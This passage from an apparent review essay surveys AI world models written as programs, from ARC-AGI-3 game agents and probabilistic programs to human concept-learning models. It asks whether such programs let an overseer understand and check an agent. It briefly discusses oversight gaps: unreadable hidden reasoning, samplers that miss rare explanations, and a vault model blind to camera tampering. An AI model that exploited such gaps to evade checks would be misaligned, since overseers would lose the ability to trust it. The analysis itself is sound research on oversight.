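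However, an agent can model a game's rules accurately without knowing its goal. In a game with a gripper and coloured blocks, the second agent's program repeatedly reproduced every observed move, but nothing had yet shown what counted as winning. The player tried one plausible target after another and took 314 actions without finishing a level.

The 16.2 per cent is the most worrying number in the table for an overseer, because the policy that played best kept a program that was usually wrong about the next frame. Over 10,354 actions, the second agent recommended a specific move 68 times, and the player followed it exactly 35 times. The program may have helped the player to think, but a person who read it would have learned little about why the player made most of its moves. The same policy later scored a perfect 100.00 with GPT-5.6 Sol and with Claude Opus 5. Neither model was run without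 a program for comparison, so these scores do not show how much the programs contributed.

In *Twin*, Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tied the agent much more closely to its program. Their software blocks every move until the program reproduces all the transitions seen so far, and it halts a plan at the first wrong prediction. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent finished 179 of the 183 levels, and 92.9 per cent of its actions followed a plan it had already tried in the program. It scored 93.3, compared with 61.1 for the same model in ordinary Codex and 7.8 when the model chose its moves directly.

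The gap between 61.1 and 93.3 probably overstates what the program contributed. Rodionov's text version also ran on Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 92.34 without having to keep a program, so good prompts and well-kept notes may account for most of the difference. The similar scores also suggest that an agent allowed to act only through a tested program can play about as well as one that writes prose. That is encouraging for the fourth premise, that a legible system can perform well enough for people to choose it.

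Programs that passed the replay test still made many errors. Skoutnev and colleagues gave the finished programs 20,790 state-action combinations that the agents had not tried. The programs predicted the whole next frame correctly in 70.1 per cent of cases, ranging from 9.9 to 98.8 per cent across games. Strict testing could also hold an agent back. In a game with a hidden countdown, the agent spent 647 of its 701 actions on one level, where testing each theory about the right order of moves used up real actions. Ordinary Codex got further by trial and error, as did OPINE-World, another agent that plans with a program.

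### Programs that nobody asked for

The official tests use games that the foundation has not published. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 on the Standard harness, the basic software that connects every model to the games. This harness does not let the model run code, but it does let it carry forward notes it chooses. GPT-6 Astra wrote these notes in a compact symbolic shorthand, unprompted. One entry recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, that the player was carrying nothing, and that it faced west. Others listed, in order, the exact changes to make to a mechanism. When the testers let the model run code, it wrote parsers, simulators and planners for each game. In a maze game it began with a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script to compare its predictions with what happened.

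The most capable model in these studies uses symbols and programs without being told to, which suggests that they help it, but they do not contain everything it relies on. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra on a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. At the same maximum effort, the score rose from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent and the cost fell by about a third. The best score on this harness was 99.9 per cent, at a lower effort setting. The testers could read the model's notes but not its hidden reasoning.

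An agent that had to pass everything on in readable notes therefore lost 36 points. That made it less competitive, but legible code would not necessarily cause the same loss, because the notes were not programs and nothing checked them against the record. Rodionov's text agents did well with an older model when they had files to work in, though on easier games, so better note-keeping tools might recover much of the loss.

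Smaller models may also do better when they can choose the form of their code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the Duck, which won a contest for open-source agents. Tufa Labs built the Duck around a language model with 27 billion parameters, and it writes and runs Python as needed. Tufa Labs found that hand-designed tools made it play worse.

### A solver without a neural network

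The agents so far all depend on a large neural network to write their programs. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a system that doesn't use one. It searches for short programs that explain a set of examples, using handwritten pattern-matchers to guide the search. Case and Danger tested it on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark without actions. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid.

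AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation tasks, in 30 seconds of CPU time and for $0.000035 per task. The neural system from NVIDIA's NVARC team, which won the 2025 contest, solved 24 per cent of a different, hidden set, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Case and Danger estimate that AlexNot is over 5,000 times cheaper than that year's leading entries. AlexNot and NVARC's system combined scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, which suggests that they solve partly different tasks.

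NVARC has four billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The ARC Prize Foundation credits much larger reasoning models with strong progress on ARC-AGI-2, but suspects that their training data included similar puzzles. AlexNot produces readable reasoning at almost no cost, but few users would accept its accuracy if they had an alternative. Case and Danger see AlexNot as evidence that neural networks would benefit from more symbolic parts, though they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

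### The price of a program as models improve

In Rodionov's scores, the benefit of a program does not decline steadily as models get better at reasoning without one. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the verification version led the text version by 5.0, 13.1, 6.8, 2.3, 6.6 and 2.8 points. With GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the lead was smaller at the higher effort level, which may mean that more thinking can partly replace the program. But scores near 100 also leave less room for a lead, and single runs are not enough to establish differences of this size.

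Results were similar with the newest model on different games. Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, with and without software that gave it planning tools, checking tools and a place to keep the programs it wrote. At medium, high and maximum effort, it won 11, 16 and 19 of the 21 public games without the software, and 19, 20 and 21 with it. With the software, the agent won as many games at medium effort as it did without the software at maximum effort. It also cost less, at $3.40 per completed level compared with $4.00. Because the software also supplied planning and checking tools, these gains cannot be credited to the programs alone.

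On present evidence, a program that the agent tests against its experience improves play but usually requires more computation. Requiring a program without such tests can hinder even a strong model. The fourth premise looks fairly safe for these games if legibility only means that a program exists. But an overseer also needs the agent to act on the program, and the best scores came from agents that were free to ignore it. Twin's score of 93.3 is the better guide to how much that stricter requirement lowers performance. It is 6.7 points below the perfect score that Lehmann and colleagues obtained with the same language model.

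The games also suit code about as well as any environment could. The foundation wrote them in Python, so a program that reproduces each one certainly exists. They have no randomness, and a computer can compare two frames exactly. Skoutnev and colleagues point out that with continuous measurements, replay would have to accept approximate matches, within a threshold that someone has to choose. If the same action can lead to different results, even the best program that predicts a single next state will sometimes fail the test, so the model has to predict probabilities instead.

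## Probabilistic programs for uncertain worlds

Suppose the lock in the corridor sometimes jams, and the key opens the door on eight of ten tries. A probabilistic program can describe this in one line, `door_open = flip(0.8)`, where `flip(p)` returns true with probability p. The replay test must now measure how probable the record is under the program, called the program's likelihood. Here the likelihood is 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067, about seven times what `flip(0.5)` would give. The original corridor program, in which the key always works, has a likelihood of zero.

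### Rain, sprinkler, wet grass

A probabilistic program can also reason from effects back to causes. This one describes a lawn:

```python
def lawn():
    rain = flip(0.2)
    sprinkler = flip(0.3)
    if rain or sprinkler:
        wet = flip(0.9)
    else:
        wet = flip(0.1)
    condition(wet)
    return rain
```

Without line 8, the program would return true on 20 per cent of its runs. The instruction `condition(wet)` keeps only the runs in which the grass is wet. With two causes that may each be present or absent, there are four cases to add up:

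| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability of the case | Probability of wet grass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.054 |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.056 |

The products add up to 0.452, and the two rows with rain contribute 0.180. The probability of rain given wet grass, called the posterior, is therefore 0.180 / 0.452, or about 40 per cent. If we also learn that the sprinkler is on, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability of rain falls back to 0.054 / 0.270, or 20 per cent. The sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass, so the grass is no longer evidence of rain. This effect, called explaining away, follows from the description of how lawns get wet and needs no separate rule.

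In Church, an early language of this kind, a programmer writes only the model, and a general-purpose algorithm computes answers to questions about it. The same lawn program can be used to infer whether it rained, whether the sprinkler was on, or how likely the grass is to be wet tomorrow. Cognitive scientists have used such programs to model human thought, including how people learn handwritten characters.

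### Why inference is the bottleneck

The table has four rows because each of the two unknown causes can take two values. With n such causes, the table has 2ⁿ rows, so 30 causes give more than a billion. Algorithms can often skip most of the work when each variable depends on only a few others, but no known method is fast for every program.

The usual alternative is sampling. The simplest version, rejection sampling, runs the program many times and discards every run that contradicts the observation. For the lawn, it keeps about 45 per cent of runs. But suppose the program also includes a burst pipe, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and is the only thing that can flood the cellar. If the cellar is flooded, the pipe must have burst, but there is a 90 per cent chance that none of 1,000 runs will include a burst pipe. Other samplers start from one complete explanation and change it a little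 at a time. They waste fewer runs, but they can get stuck near a common explanation and never reach the rare one that is correct.

The timings in *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) give a rough idea of how long this kind of simulation takes on current hardware. The system helps a person or a robot arm put an object down where it won't slide or topple. A camera cannot measure friction or the centre of mass, so the system draws plausible values for them and simulates each placement several times. It ran 1,024 simulated worlds in 2.2 seconds, but a full map of the stable places took about 4.4 minutes. Just before the object is released, the system compares seven positions, with three draws for each, in about half a second. With so few draws, a placement that fails one time in ten would still look safe 73 per cent of the time.

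Gen, a later system than Church, lets programmers write the inference procedure as well as the model. For the flooded cellar, they could have the procedure test the burst pipe explanation first. This can save a great deal of computation, but someone has to know in advance which explanations are worth checking.

### Many small programs, multiplied together

The gin rummy experiment showed that a language model has trouble getting a single large program right. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025) divides the work among hundreds of small programs, called experts. The system gives GPT-4o a few recorded frames of an Atari game and prompts it for possible causes of what changed. One such cause might be that touching a ladder sets the player's vertical velocity to −4. GPT-4o then turns each cause into a short Python function.

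The functions themselves are deterministic, because language models have seen far more ordinary Python than probabilistic code. PoE-World's software converts each one into a probability distribution. It puts most of the probability on the value that the function sets and spreads a little over the alternatives. If the function doesn't set an attribute, all values of that attribute are equally likely. The full model multiplies the experts' distributions:

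p(o′ | h) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(o′ | h)^θᵢ

Here o′ is the next observation, h is the history of observations and actions, pᵢ is the distribution of expert i, and θᵢ is that expert's weight. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. PoE-World rescales separately for each attribute of each object, which is much easier than summing over every possible screen.

For example, suppose a player who is touching a wall presses left, and the horizontal velocity can be −2, 0 or +2. Two experts have something to contribute:

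| | −2 | 0 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pressing left moves the player left", weight 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "A wall stops the player", weight 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Product, with the weights as exponents | 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 | 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 | 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 |
| Rescaled | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The model assigns an 88 per cent probability to the player stopping. If both weights were 1, stopping and moving left would each have a probability of 47 per cent. If the wall expert's weight were 0, the expert would have no effect, because any positive number to the power of 0 is 1. It also has no effect when there is no wall nearby, because it then gives every velocity the same probability.

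A standard optimiser picks the weights that make the recorded frames most probable, with a penalty on large weights. An expert that keeps predicting things that don't happen lowers the likelihood, so its weight shrinks, and the system deletes any expert whose weight falls below 0.01. As the agent gathers experience, the system writes more experts and refits the weights. WorldCoder can't reduce the influence of one faulty part of its program in this way. For the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, it wrote a program that wrongly let the player fly and fire bullets.

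For each game, PoE-World started with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames (less than a minute of play) and then took at most 3,000 steps of its own. It received lists of objects instead of pixels. WorldCoder had the same data and planner.

| Agent | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.67 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.00 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.33 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | 0 |
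| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 0 |

Pong is played to 21 points and scored by the difference between the sides, so PoE-World still lost by about 12 points, but PPO, the conventional learner, needed more than a million steps to overtake it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent earned its 100 points by collecting a key, which takes at least 100 actions and which the demonstration did not include. Using the same learned programs and no new demonstration, the agent also collected the key in a rebuilt level with more skulls and ladders.

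The planner reached the key in only five of nine tries, so the perfect score of 100 appears to count the best of several runs. On randomly chosen frames, the model predicted the whole next observation correctly 31 per cent of the time. Extra constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet are not level with the conveyor belt, accounted for part of the planner's success. Without them, accuracy was almost the same, at 30 per cent, but the planner succeeded only twice in nine tries. Nine tries is a small sample, although the result fits the earlier evidence that next-step accuracy predicts planning success poorly.

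The model of *Montezuma's Revenge* has more than 4,000 lines, compared with fewer than 100 for WorldCoder's. Each function is short and easy to follow, but no single function gives the model's prediction. In the example, the wall expert gives stopping a probability of 0.8. If it were the only expert bearing on that attribute, its weight of 2 would raise the model's prediction to 0.97. To work out the prediction, a reader needs all the experts that bear on the attribute and their weights.

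### Learning the laws in one life

PoE-World relies on ten handmade synthesis modules for Atari-style games and a demonstration from a person. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for both. Its system, OneLife, learns without rewards from a single episode of Crafter-OO, a survival game in which the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies. A language model plays, with the instruction to discover as many of the game's mechanics as it can, since an agent that moved at random would die before seeing much. The model receives the complete game state as structured text.

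OneLife calls its small programs laws, and each has a precondition and an effect. A law about zombies might apply only when a zombie is on the map, and its effect would be a distribution over the squares the zombie could move to. The model multiplies the predictions of the laws whose preconditions hold, again with learned exponents. During fitting, each transition changes only the exponents of those laws, so hundreds of steps of walking around don't change the exponent of a law about making swords.

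To test OneLife, Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state with false ones, such as a state in which the player makes a stone pickaxe without the necessary materials. Although OneLife could read the game's full state, it ranked the true next state first only 18.7 per cent of the time. The same laws scored 10.8 per cent with weights fitted by PoE-World's method and 13.0 per cent with no fitting, while guessing scored 8.5 per cent. OneLife also did better than the PoE-World version in 16 of 23 scenarios.

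The learned model did better at comparing plans. Khan and colleagues wrote a good plan and a bad one for each of three scenarios, and simulations in the model favoured the good one every time, though guessing would get all three right one time in eight. One pair compared making a sword before fighting zombies with attacking them immediately. The model predicted damage rates of 2.03 and 1.67, while the rates in the real game were 2.0 and 1.0, so it underestimated the benefit of the sword.

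### Code for the rules, a graph for the chances

Both systems assume that the attributes of the next state are independent of one another given the past. This is a poor assumption for a business, where a day with few customers also brings little profit. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) splits the world model in two. A language model writes ordinary code for everything with a definite result, such as paying for a new oven. A Bayes net, like the one Christiano and colleagues assumed inside the vault's predictor, models the random quantities and the dependencies between them.

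To find the arrows between the variables, the system first has the language model draft several networks from a written description of the business. A search then changes these networks at random and tends to keep the changes that raise a score. The score rewards a good fit to the recorded data and subtracts a penalty for each arrow. It also includes the probability that the language model outputs "yes" when prompted to judge whether the network is consistent with the description. Finally, the system trains a small neural network for each random variable to predict its distribution from the variables that point to it.

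In a coffee-shop simulator, the search found that satisfied customers bring in more customers on the same day, an effect missing from the description. It also added a false arrow between the stocks of coffee and milk, an error that is easy to spot in the diagram. An agent that planned with this network had an average of 9,951 in the till after 50 days. With a version that predicted each variable independently, the average was 4,853 and some runs went bankrupt, though the two versions' average prediction errors were statistically indistinguishable. The independent version presumably predicted each number about right but missed how the numbers move together, which a planner needs to account for when setting a price.

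The second test was a theme park with rides, shops and staff. CASSANDRA's agent was solvent after 50 days in about 95 per cent of runs, compared with 29 per cent for the independent version and 27 per cent for the best agent that used a language model as its simulator. Favourable conditions contributed to these results. The 84 training records came from a planner with access to the true simulator, and people had to decide beforehand which variables were random. In the coffee shop, the planner also used the real simulator for the deterministic part.

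The diagram shows that the number of customers depends on satisfaction. It doesn't show by how much, or even in which direction, because that information is in the neural network's weights.

### Models written on demand

Each of these models describes one environment and took much data or computation to build, but people can reason about situations they have never met. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, proposed that a machine could do the same by translating language into a probabilistic program. In the lawn example, "it rains one day in five" would become a definition, "the grass is wet" a condition, and "did it rain?" a query. The language model only translates, and the inference algorithm produces the answer. Wong and colleagues illustrated the idea with small examples about uncertain events, family relations, physical scenes and other people's plans,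 and presented it as a direction for research.

In that work the language usually spelled out what mattered. The Model Synthesis Architecture, which Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, tested against human judgments, has to work out for itself which considerations are relevant. It takes a short story about a sports tournament and proceeds in five steps:

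1. A language model translates each result and each question into code, using functions that do not exist yet, such as `lost(...)`.
2. It writes down background knowledge in English, for example that stronger athletes tend to row faster. It drafts this eight times.
3. It lists which variables depend on which others, and the system keeps the draft and list that the language model rates highest.
4. It writes a probabilistic program that defines all the missing functions.
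5. Rejection sampling runs the program and returns a distribution for each answer.

Human participants read the same stories and judged, for example, how strong an athlete was, how hard the athlete had tried in a particular match, and who would win the next one. The 78 participants in the first experiment received a detailed explanation of how strength and effort combine. The second experiment had 80 participants and left out most of this explanation. In the third, 20 participants judged stories to which other people had added their own remarks, such as that a competitor had just had an energy drink.

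The programs' answers generally agreed with the average human answer about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. They were closer to people's judgments than the answers of the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B, whether or not it reasoned in words first. The advantage was largest in the third experiment, and there was little difference in the biathlon stories. The language model's answers tended to change too much after a surprise. One unexpected defeat could turn its estimate of a strong athlete from high to low, whereas a program weighs the defeat against the other evidence.

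These results concern resemblance to people, not correctness. The language model is also old, and Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to do better, both at answering directly and at writing programs. But the experiments suggest that a program can be close to how people think about such a situation, which would make the program easier for them to follow.

### What a reader can check

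One of the tug-of-war programs gives each athlete a 5 per cent chance of pulling a shoulder muscle in a match and multiplies their strength by 0.7 afterwards. A reader who knows the sport can dispute both numbers and change them. Wong and colleagues found errors by reading the code. Some programs did not average the rowers' speeds, although the English notes called for an average, and others ignored the word "future" in a remark about an injury that would affect future matches.

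Another excerpt in their paper has a subtler problem. A remark describes a canoe racer as a newcomer, and the English notes add that inexperienced racers try less hard and are probably weaker. The program then defines an inexperienced racer as one whose effort and strength are both below certain thresholds. This drops the "probably" and makes a strong newcomer impossible, and the function's name would mislead anyone who did not read its body. The third premise fails here, though a careful reader can catch the error.

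The inference procedure is harder to check. The figure of 40 per cent isn't written in the lawn program, and a reader can confirm it only because there are just four cases to add up. For larger programs, the answer also depends on the algorithm and on how long it runs. Wong and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each question in the first two experiments but only 500 in the third, because the unusual remarks made rejection sampling slow. If an explanation has a posterior probability of 1 in 500, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 500 samples includes it. An overseer couldn't detect this from the program's text and would have to inspect the sampler's settings or run it again for longer.

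A reader also cannot see why the language model chose 5 per cent, or what the seven rejected drafts contained. Wong and colleagues report that the programs often relied too heavily on the examples in the prompt. The most serious errors may be omissions. The lawn program at the start of this section has no variable for a burst pipe, so it cannot infer that a pipe has burst, whatever the evidence. Likewise, a vault program with no variable for camera tampering would in effect set the probability of tampering to zero, and no video could raise it.

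## Programs as models of how people learn concepts

The programs that Wong and colleagues generated gave answers close to people's judgments about athletes. Some cognitive scientists would expect this, because they think people understand the world through intuitive theories, which have much in common with programs. Ahmed and colleagues compare these theories to scientific ones. An intuitive theory explains what we observe through causal laws, and each domain has its own laws. Intuitive physics uses mechanics to predict how objects move, while intuitive psychology uses people's beliefs, desires and plans to predict what they do.

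Suppose Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and her brother moves them to the table while she is out. A program for this scene needs a variable for where the keys are, another for where Anna believes they are, and a rule that people look for things where they believe them to be. It predicts that Anna will open the drawer. If she goes straight to the table instead, we can use the same program to infer from her action that somebody probably told her.

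Researchers who model human concepts as programs claim that concepts, like functions in a program, consist of simpler parts that people can recombine, and that they describe how things come about. They don't claim that the brain literally runs code. Ahmed and colleagues cite studies in which theory learning best described how people learned new games, and one that found neural representations of such theories in the prefrontal cortex.

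This is relevant to the third premise, that a program's terms mean what a reader takes them to mean. If a person's concept of a key is something like a short procedure (it can be carried, and it opens a lock), then a world model could contain much the same procedure under the name `key`, and the name would mean much the same thing in the program as it does to the reader.

### Characters as drawing programs

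The best-known test of this idea uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, most of them unfamiliar to any given person. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum released it with Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a model that represents each character as a program for drawing it. Their 2019 paper, *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed progress on a set of tasks they had published in 2015.

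Such a program builds strokes out of simple pen movements and specifies how the strokes connect. The program is probabilistic, so each run produces a slightly different drawing, just as a person's handwriting varies each time they write a letter. BPL is first trained on 964 characters from 30 alphabets, including recordings of people drawing them. It learns which movements and arrangements are common, and this determines its prior, the probability it gives a program before seeing the new character.

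BPL then needs only one image of a new character to infer a program for it, using Bayes' rule:

P(program | image) ∝ P(image | program) × P(program)

Suppose the image shows a cross, and consider two programs with invented probabilities. One draws the cross with two long strokes and gives the image a likelihood of 0.3. The other draws four short strokes that meet in the middle and fits the ink slightly better, with a likelihood of 0.5. But people seldom draw a cross with four strokes, so that program has a prior of 0.001, compared with 0.02 for the two-stroke program. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.006 for two strokes and 0.0005 for four, so the two-stroke program has a probability of about 92 per cent.

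In the one-shot classification test, the learner sees one image of a new character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Guessing gives an error rate of 95 per cent. The table shows the error rates that Lake and colleagues collected. "Enlarged" means that researchers quadrupled the number of training characters by adding rotated copies. The last two networks also trained on other altered images.

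| Learner | 30 alphabets | 5 alphabets | 30 alphabets, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (no training) | at most 4.5% | – | – |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | – | – |
| Siamese network | – | – | 8.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% |

The human error rate is an upper bound because the participants answered quickly and earned nothing extra for correct answers. (One passage of the same paper gives BPL's error as 4.5 per cent, but the table and the main text both give 3.3.) Lake and colleagues care most about the five-alphabet column, since most people learn to read and write only one or a few alphabets. BPL did almost as well when trained on only five alphabets, while the prototypical network's error more than doubled.

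However, BPL had an advantage in its data. *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017), which introduced the network in the last row, notes that BPL uses recordings of human pen strokes. The networks learned from images alone, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of representing characters as programs.

BPL can also draw, and in separate tests judges tried to tell its output from people's, with 50 per cent being the score expected from guessing. When people and BPL each drew new examples of a character they had seen once, the judges were right 52 per cent of the time, and only 3 of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance. They scored 49 per cent on characters invented for an unfamiliar alphabet and 51 per cent on characters invented without constraints. They did best, at 59 per cent, when they compared how people and BPL broke a character into strokes. This test was the closest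 to the process of writing, so BPL's way of drawing resembled people's a little less than its finished characters did.

### Neural networks since 2015

By 2019, neural networks had improved at classification, but often on easier versions of the test. Many researchers had switched to choosing among characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart. The prototypical network's error was 4.0 per cent on that version, with enlarged training data, compared with 13.7 per cent on the original. When networks drew new examples of a character, they tended to vary it too much or too little. Lake and colleagues doubted that these drawings would fool human judges, though nobody had checked. Researchers had not tried any single network on all five Omniglot tasks.

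Two years later, *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still described BPL as the best earlier method on the original test without enlarged training data. Image models have become far more capable since then, but they have trained on vast collections of images that probably include Omniglot, so a perfect score from one of them would be little evidence that it could learn from five alphabets. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a successor to BPL, by Feinman and Lake, that combines probabilistic programs with neural networks.

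### Simulating a tower of blocks

In 2013, Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum applied similar reasoning to people's judgments about physical scenes. Their intuitive physics engine, as Hu and colleagues summarise it, predicts those judgments by simulating many plausible versions of a scene and combining the outcomes, much as Hu and colleagues' own system does when placing objects.

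Someone looking at a stack of blocks cannot see exactly where each block sits, so the engine shifts the blocks slightly at random and simulates gravity. If the tower falls in seven of ten simulations, the engine predicts that the person will think it is fairly likely to fall. This can also explain people's mistakes. When a tower is balanced but looks precarious, small shifts make it fall in many of the simulations, so the engine predicts that people will wrongly expect it to fall.

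### Learning a game in minutes

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduced an agent that also explores and plans, which handwriting and falling blocks do not require of a learner. The agent, called EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), learns simple video games by writing their rules in the Video Game Description Language. The language has three kinds of statement, which describe how each kind of object moves by itself, what happens when two kinds of object touch, and how the game is won or lost. For example, a rule might let the player through a door only if they have at least one key.

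A game with ten kinds of object has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions, so EMPA learns the parts of a description separately. It assumes that the same two kinds of object always interact in the same way, so it can learn most of what there is to know about a pair from a single collision. Ten kinds of object make only 45 pairs of different kinds. EMPA therefore plans routes just to bring untested pairs into contact. It also retests contacts when the player's possessions change, since a door may behave differently once the player has a key.

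Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Every object was a plain coloured square, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape. The players knew which buttons they could press but had to work out the rules for themselves. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

An agent that finishes four of five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.8 × 0.004 = 0.0032. If it needed 100,000 steps, it would score a hundredth of that.

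EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. It typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before learning to avoid them, whereas people and EMPA needed a handful of contacts.

DDQN started with no knowledge of games and learned from images, while EMPA received a list of objects with their positions. Tsividis and colleagues say that they used DDQN only to measure how much human-like knowledge might help, not as a serious account of human learning. The Decoder reported that a later deep-learning algorithm, Bigger, Better, Faster, mastered 26 Atari games with two hours of play, about as efficiently as people. EMPA is efficient only in how much experience it needs, as its planner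 could take up to 24 hours of computing time per game.

### A vocabulary that grows

EMPA cannot add a new kind of interaction to its language. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, starts with a few basic functions and extends its language as it learns. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, such as sorting a list of numbers or drawing a geometric figure. It then looks for pieces of code that recur in the solutions and turns the most useful ones into new functions, which later searches can use as single steps. It also trains a neural network to predict which functions a new task will need.

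Suppose five solutions share a fragment of six instructions. Writing it out every time takes 30 instructions. Defining it once as a function takes six, and calling it five times takes five more, for a total of 11. DreamCoder adds functions that reduce the total description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the library and the solutions. The new function also makes search easier. With ten basic functions, the fragment is one of a million possible six-step sequences. Once it is a function, it is one of 11 options for a single step.

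DreamCoder appeals to psychologists because it builds new functions out of old ones, much as people seem to build new concepts. But people may not recognise the functions it adds. The functions have no meaningful names, so a reader has to work out what each one does. They also depend on the tasks, which people chose. A program fragment that recurs in solutions to human puzzles is more likely to correspond to a human idea than one that recurs in models of turbulent air.

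### What the right program leaves out

The comparisons so far mostly involve models that researchers designed for the task. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, compared people with general-purpose language models. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including games and simple simulations of things such as growing plants. The player first explores a world without a goal or a score, for as long as it likes, and then takes one of three tests:

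- **Masked frames.** The player watches a partly hidden sequence and picks the correct final frame from six options.
- **Change detection.** One of the rules changes during play, and the player has to identify the moment when this happens.
- **Planning.** The player has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The human score was 90.2 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent for o3, the best of the five models first tested. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, later scored 39.9 per cent. About 20 people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores instead of the average to filter out those who made little effort, while each model had one attempt. Newer models would probably do better, given how quickly scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen this year.

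People and models also explored differently. People used an eighth of their actions to restart the world and another eighth to wait and see what would happen. The five original models used less than 7 per cent of theirs for the two combined. After a restart, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would to change one thing and watch its effect. By the end, people had triggered 92.5 per cent of a world's rules on average, compared with 69 to 83 per cent for the models. People therefore acted somewhat like scientists testing a theory, as the hypothesis of intuitive theories predicts. But AutumnBench scores only behaviour, so it cannot show whether a person's theory has the form of a program.

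Warrier and colleagues also built an agent that had the true program of each world, and it still scored below people on all three tests. It used crude methods, such as acting at random to look for rule changes and planning at most ten steps ahead. Better software would surely raise its scores, but the result shows that much of people's skill lies outside the transition function, in deciding what to try and how to use what they know.

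### Does a good fit mean shared concepts?

A model can predict people's answers without containing the concepts they use. For example, a block that sticks out over the edge of a table falls if its centre is beyond the edge, but an observer can judge the centre's position only to within about a centimetre (one standard deviation). One program draws thousands of possible positions and simulates gravity for each. If the centre appears to be a centimetre inside the edge, the block falls in about 16 per cent of the simulations. Another program takes the apparent distance from the centre to the edge and looks up the probability in a table of the normal distribution. It agrees with the simulation for every such block, although it doesn't represent gravity or falling. People's judgments about whether single blocks will fall therefore cannot be used to tell which program is closer to how they think.

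If a simulation and a lookup table give the same answers to one question, we can distinguish them by asking others. For example, only the simulation can also predict where a falling block will land. This is a good reason for Lake and colleagues to insist that one model should handle all five Omniglot tasks. This requirement narrows the range of programs that fit, though it will rarely leave only one.

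A model can also match people's scores while behaving differently. Tsividis and colleagues report that EMPA moved faster than most people and never overlooked an available action, which people sometimes did. But it did not take into account that games almost always have just one way to win, so it sometimes kept looking for others. These differences tended to cancel out, which helped make EMPA's overall efficiency look similar to people's.

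The bigger problem for the third premise is that researchers chose the building blocks. EMPA's theories could include only 14 types of interaction, such as destroying, teleporting and picking things up. EMPA also started with information about which object it controlled and which objects were walls. The games were written in the same language as its theories. Any program it found would therefore use terms that people understand, however people actually learn. BPL likewise could describe characters only as strokes. These experiments show that human terms can be enough for fast learning in a suitable domain, but not that a search with a free choice of terms would arrive at the same ones.

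Defenders reply that people don't start from nothing either. A person who meets a new game already knows about objects, obstacles and goals, and Tsividis and colleagues set out to model learning that begins with this knowledge, without explaining where it came from. Lake and colleagues make the same point about handwriting, and admit that the structure they built into BPL is controversial. Both groups removed parts of their models and found that performance suffered. When EMPA explored at random instead of planning experiments, it failed about as many games as DDQN. This is good evidence that the built-in structure helps, but a different structure might work as well.

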